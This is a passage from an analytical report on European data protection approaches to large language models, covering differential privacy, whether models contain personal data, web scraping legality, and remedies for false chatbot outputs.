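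The usual method for language models is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It limits how much each example can affect each parameter update, then adds random noise. Developers who use it also state a second number, δ, which is a small allowance added to the right-hand side of the formula. The group's definition omits δ, although the group recommends DP-SGD as one of the most feasible approaches.

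The protection depends on what counts as a record. The group prefers to protect larger units, such as everything from one user, because the same information often appears in several places. But to limit a user's total influence, a developer must know which texts belong to that user. This may be impossible on the open web, where people write under different names and many pages have no named author. Even if the developer knew who wrote every text, limiting each user's influence would not protect the physiotherapist, because someone else wrote the forum post about her.

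The group also warns against the popular shortcut of training a model normally on web text and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on private data. This protects only the fine-tuning data and relies on the false assumption that publicly accessible text carries no privacy risk.

Since the paper appeared, Google has trained a language model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tests on about a million training passages detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

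The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven records, the factor in the formula rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is practically no protection. This is the worst case the mathematics allows, and the memorisation test suggests that the model does much better. For someone whose details appear repeatedly, the evidence of protection therefore comes from the test rather than the mathematical proof.

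The protection also makes the model less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, while a normally trained Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that were too new for its original training data. When the model wrote about those products, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Only the drop at ε = 8 was statistically significant. VaultGemma, the only model they tested that was pre-trained with differential privacy, was also less accurate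 than ordinary Gemma models. The private models made up facts in place of those they had failed to learn, rather than only leaving them out. IWGDPT warns about the cost, complexity and reduced performance of differential privacy, but not about this conflict with its own principle of accuracy.

An auditor can check a claim of differential privacy better than most other claims, by asking for ε, δ and the unit of protection. The group does not say which values are acceptable or when a developer should use the technique.

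### Local models and advice to authorities

The chapter on local LLMs describes a trend and gives developers no instructions. Local models keep the user's prompts private, but they can increase the privacy risk to people in the training data, which the group does not discuss. A developer can add the physiotherapist's number to a filter on its own servers, but it cannot easily update every copy that people have downloaded. Those copies also give outsiders the access to parameters that Hu and colleagues needed to recover the postcodes. Sinha and colleagues also warn that open models make it much easier to extract training data. VaultGemma is one answer, since it is both small and open, but its users have to accept a much weaker model.

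The paper's advice to data protection authorities (DPAs) is its least specific. The group names no staffing level, budget or deadline for the expertise and partnerships it wants DPAs to build. The unlearning studies support its case for expertise, because an official who only asked the chatbot questions would have concluded that the postcodes were gone. But they also show that a DPA needs access to the model itself, as well as expertise, to check whether a developer has deleted something. The group does not recommend that legislators guarantee that access.

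## Where other regulators agree and disagree

The working paper seems to have attracted little public commentary. The Berlin and Polish data protection authorities posted it on their websites, and the German law firm Loschelder called it "wegweisend" (pioneering) in a client newsletter in January 2025. The newsletter mostly summarises the paper but is more optimistic about machine unlearning, which it presents as a way to remove data from a finished model. The group had concluded that nobody could yet say how well unlearning works.

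Timing probably contributed to the silence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, adopted its own opinion on AI models on 17 December 2024, eleven days after the date on the working paper and ten days before the BfDI announced the paper to the press. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers four questions from the Irish authority, which had pointed out that its counterparts had no common position. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the answers when they investigate, so a company that expects an investigation has more reason to study the opinion than the Berlin Group's recommendations.

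The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has also drafted guidelines. According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), they cover chatbot memory, AI agents and leaks of training data. A bureau was due to review the draft in mid-September 2026, and the organisation planned to adopt it in November.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

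Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, argues that large language models do not contain personal data. Its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, explains that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training then adjusts the parameters so that "ller" becomes a more likely continuation of "Mü" than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner considers this a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person or to something they own.

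The commissioner accepts that researchers have made models reproduce training data, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under the court's case law, a person is identifiable only if someone could identify them lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and checking the results requires training data that developers rarely publish. Getting around a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany. The commissioner gives little weight to the $200 cost of the attack on ChatGPT, because that figure excludes the researchers' time and the work of checking the results. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

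The comparison with statistics fits most of what a model learns. One person's blog, for example, has almost no effect on how a model uses the past tense. But GPT-2 reproduced someone's fax number, which a statistical report would not contain. The argument that tokens don't identify anyone would apply equally to letters of the alphabet, yet text made of those letters can identify Mia Müller. The argument about effort is weaker now, because the later book extractions from Gemini and Grok did not require bypassing any safeguards. And a person who checks whether a model reveals her own phone number doesn't need the training data to know if the answer is right.

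Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, claims that whatever a model retains does not meet the legal definition of personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported this as a broader finding that models don't memorise personal information. The HmbBfDI advises organisations to install filters against extraction, though it doubts in a footnote that the extracted records would be personal data.

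The EDPB starts from the opposite assumption. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous. Authorities should decide case by case, and accept that a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

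- that someone could extract from the model the personal data of people in the training set
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Data protection authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. For other models, the developer has to supply evidence, including the results of simulated attacks. The European Data Protection Board warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the evidence is insufficient, the authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

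The two sides also disagree about membership inference. The EDPB includes it among the attacks that developers should test. Hamburg sets it aside because it shows how a developer trained the model but not what the model stores. This is the better of Hamburg's technical points, but learning that someone's record was in a hospital's training data can itself cause harm.

The second of the Board's conditions is very hard for a general chatbot to meet. If a user asks for a head of government's date of birth and gets the right answer, the output relates to someone in the training data. Most general-purpose LLMs would probably not count as anonymous for this reason alone, though the Board does not say so. Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on who holds it. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymisation that take account of a Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*. Malta's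 data protection authority, the IDPC, explains that the assessment may vary from one organisation to another. A developer that holds the training data could then find it harder to claim anonymity than a customer that has only the model.

The IWGDPT takes no position on the legal question. Because models can memorise text, it advises developers to treat them with "the same risk-appropriate considerations" as their training data. This advice is sensible and clear for a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient notes, which should restrict access to the model as strictly as access to the notes. It is harder to apply to a model trained on the open web. Taken literally, it would make releasing such a model as serious as republishing all the scraped text, which few developers of open models would accept.

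The group takes a firmer position on deletion, where it clearly disagrees with Hamburg. It holds that a developer must erase a record from the database and also remove the record's influence from the model and anything else derived from that record. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI), who chairs the group, also differs from Hamburg in emphasis. When the BfDI (2025) opened a public consultation on AI models that July, it stated that LLMs can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

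For the physiotherapist named on the forum page, the three positions lead to different results.

| | HmbBfDI | EDPB | IWGDPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain her data? | No | It depends on the model, and the developer has to prove that it does not | It may, so the developer should handle the model as carefully as the training data |
| What can she have erased? | The page in the training data, and her details in prompts and answers | These, and possibly what the model retains. If the training was unlawful, an authority can order deletion of the whole model | These, and the page's influence on the model, although the group doubts that the methods for removing it work |

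Deleting a whole model because of one forum page would hardly be proportionate, and the EDPB tells authorities to weigh the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and the cost. It mentions retraining as another remedy. Deletion is a more realistic threat where a developer had no lawful basis for most of its training data.

The dispute also affects companies that buy models. Hamburg holds that a developer's unlawful training has no effect on whether a customer may use the model. The EDPB expects the customer to check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement, and to check more thoroughly if the customer's own use is risky. But the EDPB agrees with Hamburg that if the model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. A developer that broke the law in training therefore has a strong incentive to prove that its model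 retains no personal data.

### Is scraping lawful?

Most LLMs would not exist without scraping, which the Dutch data protection authority considers almost always illegal. The Berlin Group relies on the authority's guidance of 1 May 2024 in its chapter on risks. As the group reports it, the authority objected that scrapers have no lawful basis for processing people's data and don't tell them about it. The only available basis would be legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. According to the authority, a purely commercial interest does not qualify. The group writes that the authority "ruled" this, but the document was guidance, not a decision in a case.

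The Court of Justice rejected the point about commercial interests on 4 October 2024, two months before the working paper came out, holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to the law. The Dutch authority had fined the country's tennis association, the KNLTB, €525,000 for passing members' details to sponsors for payment. The association still had to show that the disclosure was necessary, when it could have asked its members first, and that they could have expected it. The group had adopted its text in June, but it could have added a note about the ruling before publication.

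The EDPB cited the judgment in its opinion and gave developing a chatbot as an example of a possible legitimate interest. The developer must then show that it needs the personal data, which the Board considers unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the purpose. Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. What those people could reasonably expect depends partly on the website, its privacy settings and whether they know their data is online. This is close to the Berlin Group's distinction between public data and data that is merely publicly accessible.

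A developer that fails the balancing test can add safeguards beyond its legal duties. The Board suggests waiting between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object, or offering an unconditional opt-out. The developer could also exclude particularly intrusive websites and those whose operators refuse scraping.

The Dutch position is stronger on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The GDPR prohibits processing it unless a special exception applies, and a person described on a public page did not necessarily choose to publish that information. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when data is collected in bulk and cannot be separated at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Any large scrape of the web will contain many sensitive items. Applied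 strictly, this rule would make nearly all web-scale training unlawful in the EU, even if the developer has a legitimate interest.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) rely on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. In that case, the court applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that the same reasoning can cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent its collection and spread. The guidelines also relax the duty to inform people individually where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

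The analogy is weakest after training, because a developer cannot easily remove a passage from a model, whereas a search engine can remove a link within minutes of a complaint. The Board admits this, but Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the Board for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect it. The guidelines also leave out organisations that scrape the web only to make the data available to others. Common Crawl appears to be one of these, so the Board would regulate developers who use its archive but give no advice on the original collection.

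Law firms read the draft as allowing web scraping under certain conditions. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes legitimate interest as the most likely legal basis but warns that "the bar remains high". Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* says developers are much more likely to pass the balancing test if they filter data, publish lists of the sites they scrape, offer opt-outs and take measures against memorisation. These firms advise companies, so they have an interest in finding a lawful way to scrape, but their reading still fits the text better than "almost always unlawful" does. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by early December.

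The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. This exception would give developers more legal certainty than the analogy with search engines, which the Board still relied on in July 2026.

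Outside the EU, the UK's regulator published expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026, along with commitments it had obtained from the largest ones. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the two approaches broadly agree but differ on documentation and sensitive data. A developer that follows one set of rules therefore cannot assume it has met the other.

### Is blocking a false answer enough?

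Complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, show why people may want more than a filter. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's Datatilsynet about a more serious error. When a man asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town. By the time of the complaint ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Both complaints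 contain noyb's allegations rather than findings against OpenAI.

The case for blocking is strongest when the model has made up a story about a person, since there may be no false record to correct and a filter works quickly. The HmbBfDI would let the person demand correction of the output but would not require the developer to change the model, because it holds that the model contains no data about them. The EDPB lists output filters, and methods that "remove or suppress" personal data after training, among its optional safeguards. It suggests that developers let people report memorised data and show how to reproduce it, so that the developer can test whether unlearning helps.

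But a filter can miss a rephrased question, and it does not protect the man in copies of the model that other companies run. The IWGDPT's accuracy principle goes beyond blocking and calls for a process for updating the model and for warnings to users. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had concluded in May 2024 that such warnings help but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Blocking is a reasonable remedy for an invented murder, because the man has no interest in ChatGPT answering the question. It is a poor remedy for a wrong date of birth, because it can also remove correct information about a public figure, which makes the service less accurate in another way. A search of reliable sources could supply the right date without changing the model's parameters. That would correct what users see, which is what most complainants need, but it would not satisfy noyb's demand for a correction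 inside the model. Whether the law requires such a correction depends on the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB over whether a model contains personal data, since there must be data in the model for a right to rectify it to apply.

### Do the rules delay AI services in Europe?

Critics of European regulation can point to delays. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. The Irish authority had complained in June that it lacked information about the product. In June 2024, at the same authority's request, Meta postponed training its models on European users' public posts. It began the training almost a year later. Smaller companies without large legal departments may find the same requirements harder to meet.

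Two well-known cases do not show how long the average delay is, or how much of it is due to data protection law. Britain had kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR and still got Bard in March, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain the delay. Meta's delay also helped users, because the company gave them more notice and a simpler way to object before training began. However, people who wanted the new assistant had to wait longer so that those who did not want their data used to train it had a better chance to refuse.

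Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU, argues that early contact with companies can avoid later conflict. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary talks in which the regulator identifies risks before a company launches a product in Europe. Talks about AI increased significantly between 2021 and 2025, which shows that companies see some use in them. But the regulator is assessing its own work, and the number of talks doesn't show whether products launched sooner.

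Others reject the premise that speed should decide the matter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the EDPB to go further in its scraping guidelines and said that "there is nothing innovative in violating people's privacy to make more money". EPIC is arguing about what companies should be allowed to do to people for profit, so evidence about launch dates cannot rebut its argument. The argument is weaker against a hospital or university that wants to train a model for research, though such institutions would face many of the same rules.
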